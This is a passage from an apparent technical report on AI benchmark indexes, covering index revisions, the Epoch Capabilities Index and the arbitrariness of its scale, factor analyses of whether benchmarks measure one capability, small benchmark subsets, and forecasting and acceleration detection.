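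The weights can also decide which model leads. Artificial Analysis scored both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 on version 4.3 of the index. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable scored 52.0%, which put Astra ahead by 0.7 index points on that test. Fable made up the difference with higher scores on AA-Briefcase and on a scientific coding test that version 5.0.1 no longer includes.

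Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index as they saturate, and each revision can make new scores incomparable with old ones. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 with a score of 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In August, Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, the top score on version 4.3 was 53. Opus 5 itself fell from 63 to 51 because the tests were harder, so a plot of the leading score over those months would wrongly suggest that AI had become worse. A model loses 4.7 points if a test with a 10% weight on which it scores 80% is replaced by one on which it scores 33%. Astra had the top score on GDP.pdf, 33%, in the results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published with version 4.2.

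When statisticians revise the basket of goods behind a price index, they use the overlap between the old and new baskets to join the two series. The same is possible here, but no single correction fits every model. Opus 5 lost 12 points between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, while Fable 5 lost 10 between versions 4.1 and 4.3. The ECI can add a hard new benchmark without a visible break, because models tested on both the old and new benchmarks put them on the same scale, but its users have to trust its estimates of each benchmark's difficulty.

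### Anthropic's in-house version

Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) calls it an "internal fork" to avoid confusion with the public leaderboard. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of the card, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so its scores are not comparable with the published ECI.

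Even hundreds of benchmarks did not give the new model, Mythos Preview, a precise score, because most of them were too easy for it.

Anthropic used the index to check whether progress had accelerated. It fitted one straight line to the scores up to a chosen earlier model and another to the scores after it, then divided the second slope by the first. *Overview*, from the same set of summaries, gives ratios between 1.86 and 4.3, so whether progress more than doubled in speed depends on which model is chosen. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by human researchers, not to AI speeding up its own development. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation without the internal benchmarks.

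### What is a point worth?

A higher index score is fairly good evidence that one model is more capable than another. But people also use these indexes to judge whether progress is speeding up, or whether one release was a bigger advance than the last. Critics object that benchmark scores can only rank models, and that the index's formula determines the size of the gaps between them.

The objection has a simple mathematical basis. Replace capability with $K = e^{C}$ and difficulty with $L = e^{D}$. The ECI's formula becomes

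$$\text{score} = \frac{K^{\alpha}}{K^{\alpha} + L^{\alpha}},$$

which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. No benchmark result could favour one scale over the other, yet they give different pictures of progress. If the best models gain a steady 0.55 a year on the first scale, going from 1.00 to 1.55, 2.10 and 2.65, they go from 2.7 to 4.7, 8.2 and 14.2 on the second. The first series shows constant progress, while the second shows each year's gain exceeding the last.

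Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with its capability score. Their formula converts the scores of GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 (1.60, 2.09 and 2.65) into time horizons of about 4, 23 and 181 minutes. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is slightly larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in index units, but about eight times as large in minutes.

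The ECI also assumes that scores on every benchmark rise with capability along the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. If each benchmark could have any rising curve, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models. People design new benchmarks to separate current models, so newer tests may separate models more sharply than older ones did. Scores would then rise faster even if capability did not. The ECI can distinguish steeper tests from faster progress only by relying on the assumed curve.

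Epoch AI replies that the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI accepts that a score or a slope means nothing by itself, and that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index, but it maintains that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. That claim holds if only the anchors change, since a slope that doubles in ECI points also doubles in the paper's units. It fails on the exponential scale, where steady progress in ECI points looks like acceleration.

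One argument for the original scale is that its unit has a definite meaning. On a given benchmark, the same gain in capability always multiplies a model's odds of success (its score divided by the shortfall from 100%) by the same factor, wherever the model starts. Ten ECI points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. This is a good reason to prefer the scale for predicting benchmark scores, but a weaker reason to treat ECI points as units of capability in general, since doubling the odds on a test doesn't necessarily double anything outside it.

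Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variance in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. The ECI's fit evidently doesn't depend on the exact curve, which also means the data can't show which curve is right. They then refitted the index 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random, and found rates of progress mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. This tests how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks, but not how much they depend on the choice of unit.

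The dispute affects how to read one of the paper's odder results. When Ho and colleagues included older models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that the cause may be sparse data on older models, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller. If the unit is arbitrary, the result may not contradict people's impressions at all.

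Comparisons that use only order and dates avoid the problem. The paper puts GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from July 2024, at 1.66, just above the original GPT-4 of March 2023. If that order is right, a small model caught up with GPT-4 within 16 months on any scale. A forecaster with enough data can also estimate the curve that relates the index to her target instead of assuming a straight line. Anthropic's acceleration ratios still depend on the choice of scale because they compare slopes.

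## Do AI benchmarks measure one capability or several?

A single capability score makes sense if one factor explains most of the shared variation in benchmark scores. Several teams have checked this with factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence. It estimates which common factors would produce the correlations between test results, and how strongly each test depends on each factor. Most of these studies find one dominant factor, but the number of smaller factors varies between studies.

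### Three factors, then one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance in scores, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language modelling factor, a pattern that a single ability could not explain.

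However, 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and many of them were different sizes or versions of the same model. The three factors also reproduced the correlations poorly. The RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit, was 0.26, and researchers usually want 0.10 or less.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. On 12 tests, they found a strong general factor and a smaller one that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities.

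Ruan and colleagues (2024) were more interested in prediction. They reduced benchmark scores to a few principal components and used these to predict how models would do on new tasks, as Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

Naming the factors is partly a matter of judgement. Ilić and Gignac classified HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a story, as a measure of reasoning. Burnell and colleagues had labelled it a test of knowledge, but in their results it loaded on the comprehension factor.

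### Why the count depends on the rule

Analysts usually decide how many factors to keep by looking at the eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each principal component captures. With 12 standardised benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since it captures more variance than a single benchmark. Parallel analysis keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding one in random data with the same number of models and benchmarks.

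Suppose 12 benchmarks fall into two groups of six, one for each of two distinct but related abilities. Benchmarks in the same group have a correlation of 0.79 with each other, which is Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in the same category. The table shows the rules' results for different correlations between the groups, ignoring sampling error in the correlations.

| Correlation between groups | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Factors by Kaiser's rule | Parallel analysis, 96 models | Parallel analysis, 4,000 models |
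|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 9.03 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 8.55 | 1.35 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 7.95 | 1.95 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every row involves two abilities. To pass parallel analysis, the second component's eigenvalue has to exceed about 1.57 with 96 models, but only about 1.1 with 4,000. In the top row, which uses Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, both rules give one factor regardless of the number of models.

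Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard as of July 2026. The first two eigenvalues were 9.53 and 0.91, so Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis each kept one factor. But the 11 eigenvalues after the first averaged only 0.22, so the second was about four times that average. Four factors gave the best score on the BIC, a criterion that rewards a closer fit and penalises extra parameters.

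Other studies used different rules on different data. Burnell and colleagues got their three factors from the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors in 44 benchmarks and 60 models, using Kaiser's rule and a threshold for the total variance explained. Kaiser's rule is unreliable with so many benchmarks and so few models, because more than a dozen components would pass it in purely random data of that size. Kearns applied parallel analysis to a large sample of models' results on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles and kept five factors.

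### Why the main factor's share is unstable

Studies often report how much of the common variance (the variance that benchmarks share) the largest factor explains. This amount depends on how the analyst describes the factors. In the top row of the example, one description has a general factor that explains 93% of the common variance and a second factor, contrasting the two groups, that explains 7%. Another has two correlated factors, one per group, with 50% each. Both descriptions imply exactly the same correlations between benchmarks, and statisticians call switching from one description to the other a rotation.

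The share also depends on the scale of the scores, because scores flatten out near 0% and 100%. Suppose three models' scores depend only on one ability, and the models get 50%, 98% and 100% on an easy test and 0%, 2% and 50% on a hard one. The correlation between the tests is only 0.56, and the difference in difficulty could appear in a factor analysis as a difference in the abilities tested. Converting the scores to log odds, as in the rearranged ECI formula, would make the correlation 1.

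Zhu's results fit this explanation. In a three-factor model, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance in the original scores and 91.8% after a log-odds conversion. But a similar conversion had the opposite effect in Kearns's data, where the largest factor's share fell from 72% to 41% and two others had 37% and 14%. Kearns's preferred statistical model also includes each AI model's number of parameters, and Kearns credits this addition with removing the dominant factor. But the converted scores gave almost the same split without the number of parameters, so the conversion must have been responsible.

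The results of factor analysis also depend on which models are sampled. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method based on 18 abilities defined in advance, points out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that nearly all the models share or nearly all lack, because such an ability creates no differences between models and so produces no correlations. Psychologists can compare studies done decades apart because the structure of human abilities is stable enough, but the population of AI models changes every few months.

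### Release dates and model size

Newer models tend to do better than older ones on almost every benchmark, which creates correlations even between tests of unrelated skills. Suppose two standardised benchmarks have a correlation of $r$ among models of the same age, and that general progress over the period adds variance $v$ to both. Their correlation over the whole period is

$$\frac{r+v}{1+v}.$$

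If $r$ is 0.3 and progress adds twice the variance found among models of the same age ($v = 2$), the correlation is 0.77. Over a shorter period, with $v = 0.25$, it is 0.44.

Epoch AI's correlations mix long and short periods. The time-horizon results span about six years, while those for Fiction.liveBench include only models released since December 2024. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common. The medians of 0.68 and 0.79 are therefore weak evidence of how closely benchmarks agree on models released in the same month.

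Model size has a similar effect. Kearns found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between scores on the 19 sets of puzzles. Kearns then fitted a curve that predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, and subtracted the prediction from the score. The average correlation between the remainders was 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement between tests, but well under half of it.

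Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The leaderboard had 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to enter the study, but the main results come from the 96 that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

Release date explained about half of the variation in the largest factor ($R^2 = 0.505$). Zhu then removed each benchmark's linear trend with release date and repeated the factor analysis. The largest factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop of 14.9 percentage points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the adjustment may have made no difference.

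Before the analysis, Zhu had set 15 points as the threshold for a substantial drop, so the 14.9-point drop narrowly missed it. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu acknowledges that the threshold came from misreading Kearns's fall from 72% to 41% as the effect of adjusting for size. The width of the interval therefore matters much more than whether the drop reaches 15 points.

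Whether to adjust for release date depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between two current models should adjust for it, because the shared trend doesn't show how those models differ. Someone measuring the rate of progress should not, because adjusting would remove the trend they are trying to measure.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something different?

Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks imitate paid work. GDPval compares models' work on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests how well models work through a command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test how well they use software tools to serve simulated customers. Zhu tested in two ways whether these four measure an ability distinct from what the other eight measure.

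The structural test found no separate economic factor after adjusting for release date, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. That factor does not seem specifically economic, because AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, had a loading of 0.69 on it, higher than those of two economic benchmarks.

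In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. Zhu estimated the factors and regression weights from one group of AI models and measured the error on others. The table shows the typical error in standard deviations, averaged over the four economic benchmarks, using the best-performing type of predictive model for each set of predictors.

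| Predictors | Error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| First factor only | 0.950 | 11% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 0.438 | 80% |

Three factors had about 17% less squared error than the average, a difference of 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Zhu describes the method with the first factor as the baseline, but the reported test uses the average, which is a much stronger baseline. Against the first factor, the difference would have been about 0.7.

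It is surprising that the first factor predicted poorly, because a factor that represented general capability should predict nearly as well as a plain average. Zhu notes that the estimation method does not determine this factor well in these data, so the factor the program labelled first may not have represented general capability. The evidence for one dominant dimension doesn't depend on this factor, because the first principal component captured 79.4% of the total variance.

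The gain from three factors also depends on the type of prediction model. It appears with two linear models, ridge regression and the elastic net. With two decision-tree methods, three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18 in squared error. Those methods were less accurate overall, and 96 configurations are very few for them, so Zhu gives more weight to the linear results.

Another possible explanation is that scores flatten near 0% and 100%. If a hidden benchmark's scores follow general capability along a curve, a linear model with several factors can approximate the curve better than one with a single average, even when there is only one ability. Zhu used converted scores to check the structure but reports no predictive test with them, so the question remains open.

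Even if the extra dimensions are real, they are not specifically economic. Three factors also predicted seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks better than the average did, and the mean gain over all eight was 0.048, slightly larger than for the economic ones. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors, so hiding all four at once would have better tested whether they contain information that the other benchmarks lack.

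Zhu's two tests gave different answers partly because they set different standards. Parallel analysis requires a second factor large enough to stand out from random data, while the predictive test requires only a small, consistent reduction in error. The parallel analysis result is reassuring for anyone combining benchmarks into one index, but the predictive result is a reason to keep the separate scores when forecasting a particular benchmark.

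### What general capability leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the largest dimension of benchmark scores after general capability. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first principal component captured about half the variance, and all of its largest weights were positive. The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis.

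That second component gave positive weight to tests of agentic work, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had focused on coding and other agentic work, so the component plausibly reflects one company's priorities.

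Epoch AI uses this result to distinguish two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at many tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on everything at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's effort on agentic work did not bring comparable gains in advanced mathematics.

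The reason benchmark scores correlate matters when choosing a small set of indicators. If the scores all depend on one ability, a few benchmarks should remain good substitutes for the rest, but if the correlations come from developers' choices, a change in priorities could weaken them without warning.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, with answers to individual questions from over 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks. It compared six possible structures. A structure with lower misfit reproduces the correlations better. The accuracy column shows how well each structure separated right from wrong answers in data not used for fitting, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

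| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Held-out accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One factor per benchmark, unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One factor per benchmark, correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One factor per benchmark, all driven by a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general factor plus an unrelated factor per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, but with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

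Hardy and colleagues prefer a structure with the general factor plus an unrelated factor for each benchmark. The most flexible structure fitted the correlations best but predicted much worse, a sign of overfitting. A single general factor was not far behind the best structures in either fit or prediction.

Model size and instruction training were related to different benchmark-specific abilities. Models with more parameters tended to have much higher general ability and more of the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but parameter count had little relation to the other five specific abilities. Training on instructions was associated with a large gain in the ability specific to an instruction-following test and a loss in the ability specific to a test of reasoning about stories. The estimated loss was much less consistent across repeated analyses than the gain.

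Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by general ability alone, after adjusting for factors such as who had submitted each model. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Part of that turnover comes from the adjustments and from estimation error, but it shows that two rankings can be highly correlated overall and still disagree about which models are best.

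### Four axes and a mostly empty table

A single scale of ability is harder to defend when the comparison includes people as well as AI models. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy, but skilled people outside the relevant field score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing. Many AI models do well on GPQA Diamond but struggle with the puzzles, so no single ordering by ability can fit both groups.

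A version of the ECI from September 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, and includes groups of people alongside AI models. It replaces the ECI's single capability with a weighted sum,

$$a_{b1}\theta_{m1} + a_{b2}\theta_{m2} + a_{b3}\theta_{m3} + a_{b4}\theta_{m4} - d_b,$$

where $\theta_{m1}$ to $\theta_{m4}$ are the abilities of test-taker $m$, the weights $a_{b1}$ to $a_{b4}$ are the loadings of benchmark $b$, and $d_b$ sets its difficulty. An S-shaped curve turns the result into a score. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

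The four axes are fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). The developers named each axis after the benchmarks that load most purely on it.

The data are very sparse for a model that estimates four abilities per test-taker. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have scores, compared with about 19% in Ho and colleagues' work, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs converged on two different sets of axes.

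The developers added two assumptions as priors. The first requires experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. The second favors solutions in which each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, improves on its predecessor, but the data can override it. The first prior alone did not determine the axes, but with both, all ten runs produced the same four axes.

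The four-axis model predicted withheld scores much better than a one-axis model fitted to the same benchmarks, by about 1,000 on a logarithmic scale of predictive accuracy (standard error 33). The priors accounted for only about 107 of this, so most of the gain came from the extra axes. But the comparison included people and the puzzles they find easy, which a single axis was bound to fit badly, so it is weaker evidence that AI models differ from each other along four dimensions.

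Four of the ten runs still placed the groups of people and 18 small or older models differently from the other six. Both sets of placements fitted the data equally well. The best models had probably passed the average person on fluid intelligence in the majority set, but not in the other. Forecasts of when AI would overtake particular groups of people differed by months or even years between the two sets. The positions of the leading AI models relative to each other did not change.

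Gaps in the data can affect such results, as the legacy axis shows. The eight benchmarks that define this axis most purely have no results for models released after mid-2024, so the newest models' positions on it come almost entirely from the assumption that each release improves on the last. The developers therefore left the axis out of their forecasts.

### When a few benchmarks can stand in for many

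Because benchmark scores are strongly correlated, a small set of benchmarks can measure general capability nearly as well as a large one, provided it covers the main fields. Suppose, for example, that there are four fields and that every correlation equals Epoch AI's median, which is 0.79 within a field and 0.68 between fields. General capability then accounts for 68% of the variance in each benchmark's scores, field-specific skill for 11%, and noise for 21%.

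The next table shows how much of the variation in two targets would be explained by plain averages of different sets of benchmarks. To represent a comparison between models of about the same age, the last column removes half of the variance in general capability. Release date explained roughly that share of the variance in Zhu's largest factor.

| Target | Benchmarks in the set | All models | Models of the same age |
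|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | One per field (4) | 89% | 81% |
| General capability | Ten per field (40) | 95% | 91% |
| General capability | Ten on coding only | 84% | 72% |
| Coding ability | Ten in each of the other three fields (30) | 81% | 67% |
| Coding ability | One on coding | 79% | 68% |
| Coding ability | Four on coding | 94% | 90% |

For general capability, going from four benchmarks to 40 adds only six percentage points across all models. Four benchmarks from different fields do better than ten from the same field, because the ten all reflect the same specialised skill.

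A single coding benchmark is about as informative about coding ability as 30 benchmarks from other fields, and four coding benchmarks are much more informative than either. Adding more benchmarks from other fields would hardly help, because none of them measures the skill specific to coding.

Small sets of benchmarks lose more information when the models are close in age. Four benchmarks then explain 81% of general capability instead of 89%, and the gap between four and 40 benchmarks widens to ten percentage points. A set large enough to track progress over several years may be too small to rank models released in the same month.

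These percentages depend on every field having the same structure, and real fields vary. Burnell and colleagues suggested streamlining test collections by keeping tasks for each broad ability, but this requires knowing the abilities first. Someone who tracked only science and mathematics benchmarks could not have found an agentic dimension by counting factors, however carefully, because none of the tests would have measured it.

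## Does a large benchmark set predict more than a small one?

Economists have compared how well large and small panels predict the same targets over the same years. Few studies have done this with AI benchmarks. The most direct one compares an index of 38 benchmarks with single benchmarks but doesn't test any set sizes in between.

### Predicting time horizons

Ho and colleagues tested how well their index predicts METR's time horizons, which are estimated from a set of software-related tasks. Using a random sample of about 60% of the models METR had measured, they fitted a line relating the index to the logarithm of the time horizon, then used it to predict the other models' horizons. They repeated the test with single benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had results for at least five of METR's models.

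| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Index of 38 benchmarks | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond alone | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| FrontierMath alone (about ten models) | 0.97 |
| SWE-bench Verified alone, LiveBench alone | below 0 |

A negative $R^2$ means the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. If the models' horizons typically differed from their average by a factor of six, predictions would typically miss by a factor of 2.0 with the index, 2.4 with GPQA Diamond and 3.0 with the median benchmark.

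FrontierMath's $R^2$ of 0.97 rests on too few models to show whether the benchmark is an excellent guide to time horizons or an ordinary one, so it is weak evidence that one good benchmark can beat 38. There were about ten models in total, which left only about four to check the predictions. If a benchmark's true $R^2$ were 0.62, a random sample of four models would still give 0.97 or more about 8% of the time, assuming normally distributed data. With 18 benchmarks, one such result could easily be luck. Five other benchmarks also beat the index, but none of the six had more than 13 models in common with METR's data, about half as many as the index had.

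The negative results are equally hard to interpret. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software problems, so it should be closer to METR's tasks than most benchmarks are. It probably predicted poorly because of which models happened to have scores. A fair comparison would use the same models for every predictor.

The index's clearest advantage is coverage. More than half of the individual benchmarks had too few results to test, while the index could include any model with scores on at least four benchmarks.

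Predicting time horizons is also a weak test of an index, because time horizons also come from tests of AI models and have risen over time. Anything that reveals roughly when a model came out will predict them fairly well. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and estimated capability across 757 models. Ho and colleagues did not compare their index with release date, and because they split the models at random, the line was usually fitted to models both older and newer than the ones it predicted. A good result shows that the index agrees with another kind of test score, but it is little evidence that the index predicts targets outside testing, such as adoption or revenue.

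### Five benchmarks in place of 133

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, asked how many benchmarks someone must run to predict a model's scores on the rest. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, converts scores to log odds and predicts each missing score from the model's average level, the benchmark's average level and two factors. Using more than two factors made predictions of hidden scores worse.

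They then hid all of a model's scores except those on a few chosen benchmarks. The best five they found were GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the very hard questions of HLE, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and a rating for competitive programming. Predicting the hidden scores from these five gave a median error of 3.93 percentage points, compared with 4.55 for five cheaper benchmarks.

Both figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of the predictions, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same scores they then predicted, and counted the scores they had left visible as predictions with no error. Still, the chosen sets predicted clearly better than random sets of the same size, and they conclude that which benchmarks people run matters far more than how many.

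The best choice of benchmarks depends on the details of the selection, as the best choice did with lasso and economic series. Zeng and Papailiopoulos drew up four lists of ten benchmarks, using each of two error measures to select once from all benchmarks and once from only the cheap ones. Only GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro appear on all four lists. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend repeating the selection whenever the data change.

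An error of four or five points is small compared with the gap between old and new models, but not compared with the gap between close rivals. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and filled them in, the completed tables correctly ordered 84% of all pairs of models and 92% of pairs at least five points apart. These figures imply that the tables correctly ordered closer pairs only slightly more than half the time, though this is a rough estimate because both figures are medians across benchmarks.

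A small amount of well-chosen data about other models was also enough for fairly accurate predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of only the five models most similar to the one in question, with all names removed, and asked it to predict the hidden score. Its median error was 4.70 points, almost the same as BenchPress's 4.63 with the whole table. With the names included, the error fell to 3.50, though GPT-5.5 may have memorized some published results.

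*SimBA* (2025) ran a similar test on three older collections of benchmarks. It chose a representative subset of each collection and used it to predict held-out models' scores on the remaining benchmarks. Ridge regression gave average squared errors between 0.002 and 0.005, equivalent to typical errors of about four to seven percentage points if scores run from 0 to 1.

Including more models in the data also improves predictions, but the gains level off. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) predicted scores on four tests of image understanding from 13 or 14 other benchmarks. With one model to learn from, the average error was between 11 and 21 points. Adding models reduced the error, but going from 64 to 128 reduced it by at most 0.3 points.

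### Fewer questions per benchmark

Another way to save effort is to keep the benchmarks and ask fewer questions from each. The best-known example is tinyBenchmarks (2024), which uses item response theory to pick the most informative questions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe several successors. MetaBench (2025) keeps 3% of the questions from six benchmarks. Scales++ (2025) reduces the resources needed for testing 18-fold with an average error of 2.9%, and chooses questions without using earlier models' answers. DISCO (2026) picks the questions on which models' answers differ most.

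Questions chosen because they worked well for past models might work less well on new material. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) checked whether shortened tests could predict how models compare on fresh questions. Tests drawn from a whole benchmark did almost as well on fresh questions as on the original ones. Tests drawn separately for each subject did slightly worse, and tinyBenchmarks was among the methods with the largest drops. Even on the original questions, a subject's shortened test could reliably distinguish two models only if they differed a lot on that subject.

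Cutting questions makes each benchmark's score noisier but leaves the range of skills unchanged. This is very different from cutting benchmarks, although these studies are sometimes taken as evidence for small sets of indicators. In the earlier example with four fields, general capability accounts for 68% of the variance in a benchmark's scores, field-specific skill for 11% and noise for 21%. Suppose also that models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that models answer about half the questions correctly, and that a tracker can run at most 1,000 questions.

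| How the tracker uses 1,000 questions | Typical error in measuring general capability |
|---|---|
| One benchmark, 1,000 questions | 8.6 points |
| 40 benchmarks across four fields, 25 questions each | 3.1 points |

Sampling questions adds about 1.6 points of noise in both cases. The difference comes from skills and quirks specific to one benchmark, which adding more questions to it can't average out. Shortened benchmarks therefore make it easier to follow many indicators, but they don't show that a few are enough.

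### Forecasting later models

Most of these tests, like the hidden-benchmark test in *One Capability or Many?*, predict some of a model's scores from its other scores. Forecasting a future model's scores is harder because it has no scores yet to predict from.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, came closer to a real forecast. They took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, sorted them by release date into four groups, and predicted each group after the first from the earlier ones. One approach summarised each model by the first principal component of its scores on the other five benchmarks. Another used its Arena rating, which is based on users' votes.

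The test had two versions. The first used the later model's known component or rating to predict its score on the remaining benchmark. The second used only the model's release date, so it had to forecast the component or rating before predicting the score. The table gives the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points.

| Summary of capability | Summary known, all later models | Only the date known, best later models |
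|---|---|---|
| First component of five benchmarks | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Arena rating | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| None (release date alone) | 14.6 | 12.5 |

Five benchmarks predicted better than a single rating by a little over one point in both tests, and both predictors did better than the release date. This is modest evidence for combining several benchmarks. The last column is based on few models, so its gaps are especially uncertain. An intermediate step can also make predictions worse. When Pimpale and colleagues started from training compute instead of the release date, going through the Arena rating raised the error from 11.9 to 19.7.

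Pimpale and colleagues did not test how the error changed with the number of benchmarks. For their own forecasts, they chose the Arena rating even though the benchmark component had done better, because almost every leading model had a rating while many lacked the necessary benchmark scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the results of 27 newer models using only models released earlier, plus one, five or ten of each new model's own scores. The median error fell from 9.20 points with one score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

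Part of that fall occurs only because the revealed scores again count as perfect predictions. Suppose a model has 30 known scores, about the average in these data, and the errors follow a bell curve. Revealing ten scores would then lower the median error from 9.2 to about 4.5 points even if ten scores predicted the rest no better than one did. On the same assumptions, the typical error on the scores still hidden was about 9.6 points with one score revealed, 6.2 with five and 5.4 with ten. Most of the real improvement therefore came from the first five scores.

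A brief search found no study that tested how the number of benchmarks affects the accuracy of forecasts about later models, when the forecasts use none of those models' results. Such a study would choose several past dates, build indexes from perhaps 3, 10 and 40 benchmarks using only the scores published by each date, and use each index to forecast the same later outcome.

The back-test that Ho and colleagues ran from September 2024 used only the full index, so it can't show whether a smaller set would have predicted better. A larger set, though, would probably not have fixed the error that the back-test showed. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cut-off was a reasoning model, while the earlier trend came from older types of model. More benchmarks would have measured those older models more precisely without revealing that a new training method was about to raise scores.

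The choice of starting year also mattered. When Ho and colleagues added data from before 2023, the estimated rate of progress fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, and the back-test underestimated later progress by more. The early data were sparse and showed slower progress than later years, so the longer record didn't help here as it usually does in forecasting.

### Detecting an acceleration

The acceleration detector also uses the full index. It fits two joined straight lines to the scores of models that were the best at their release, and estimates the date of the bend from the data. It raises an alarm if the second line is steep enough relative to the first. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling in speed two to three months after it happened.

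Noise had the largest effect on the delay. When Ho and colleagues raised it from half the baseline level to four times that level, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter of them did.

The arithmetic of fitting a line explains why noise is hard to overcome. Suppose that after the bend, $r$ new leading models arrive each month, and that their scores scatter around the trend with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $T$ months, the standard error of the new slope is about

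$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{12}}{\sqrt{r}\;T^{3/2}}.$$

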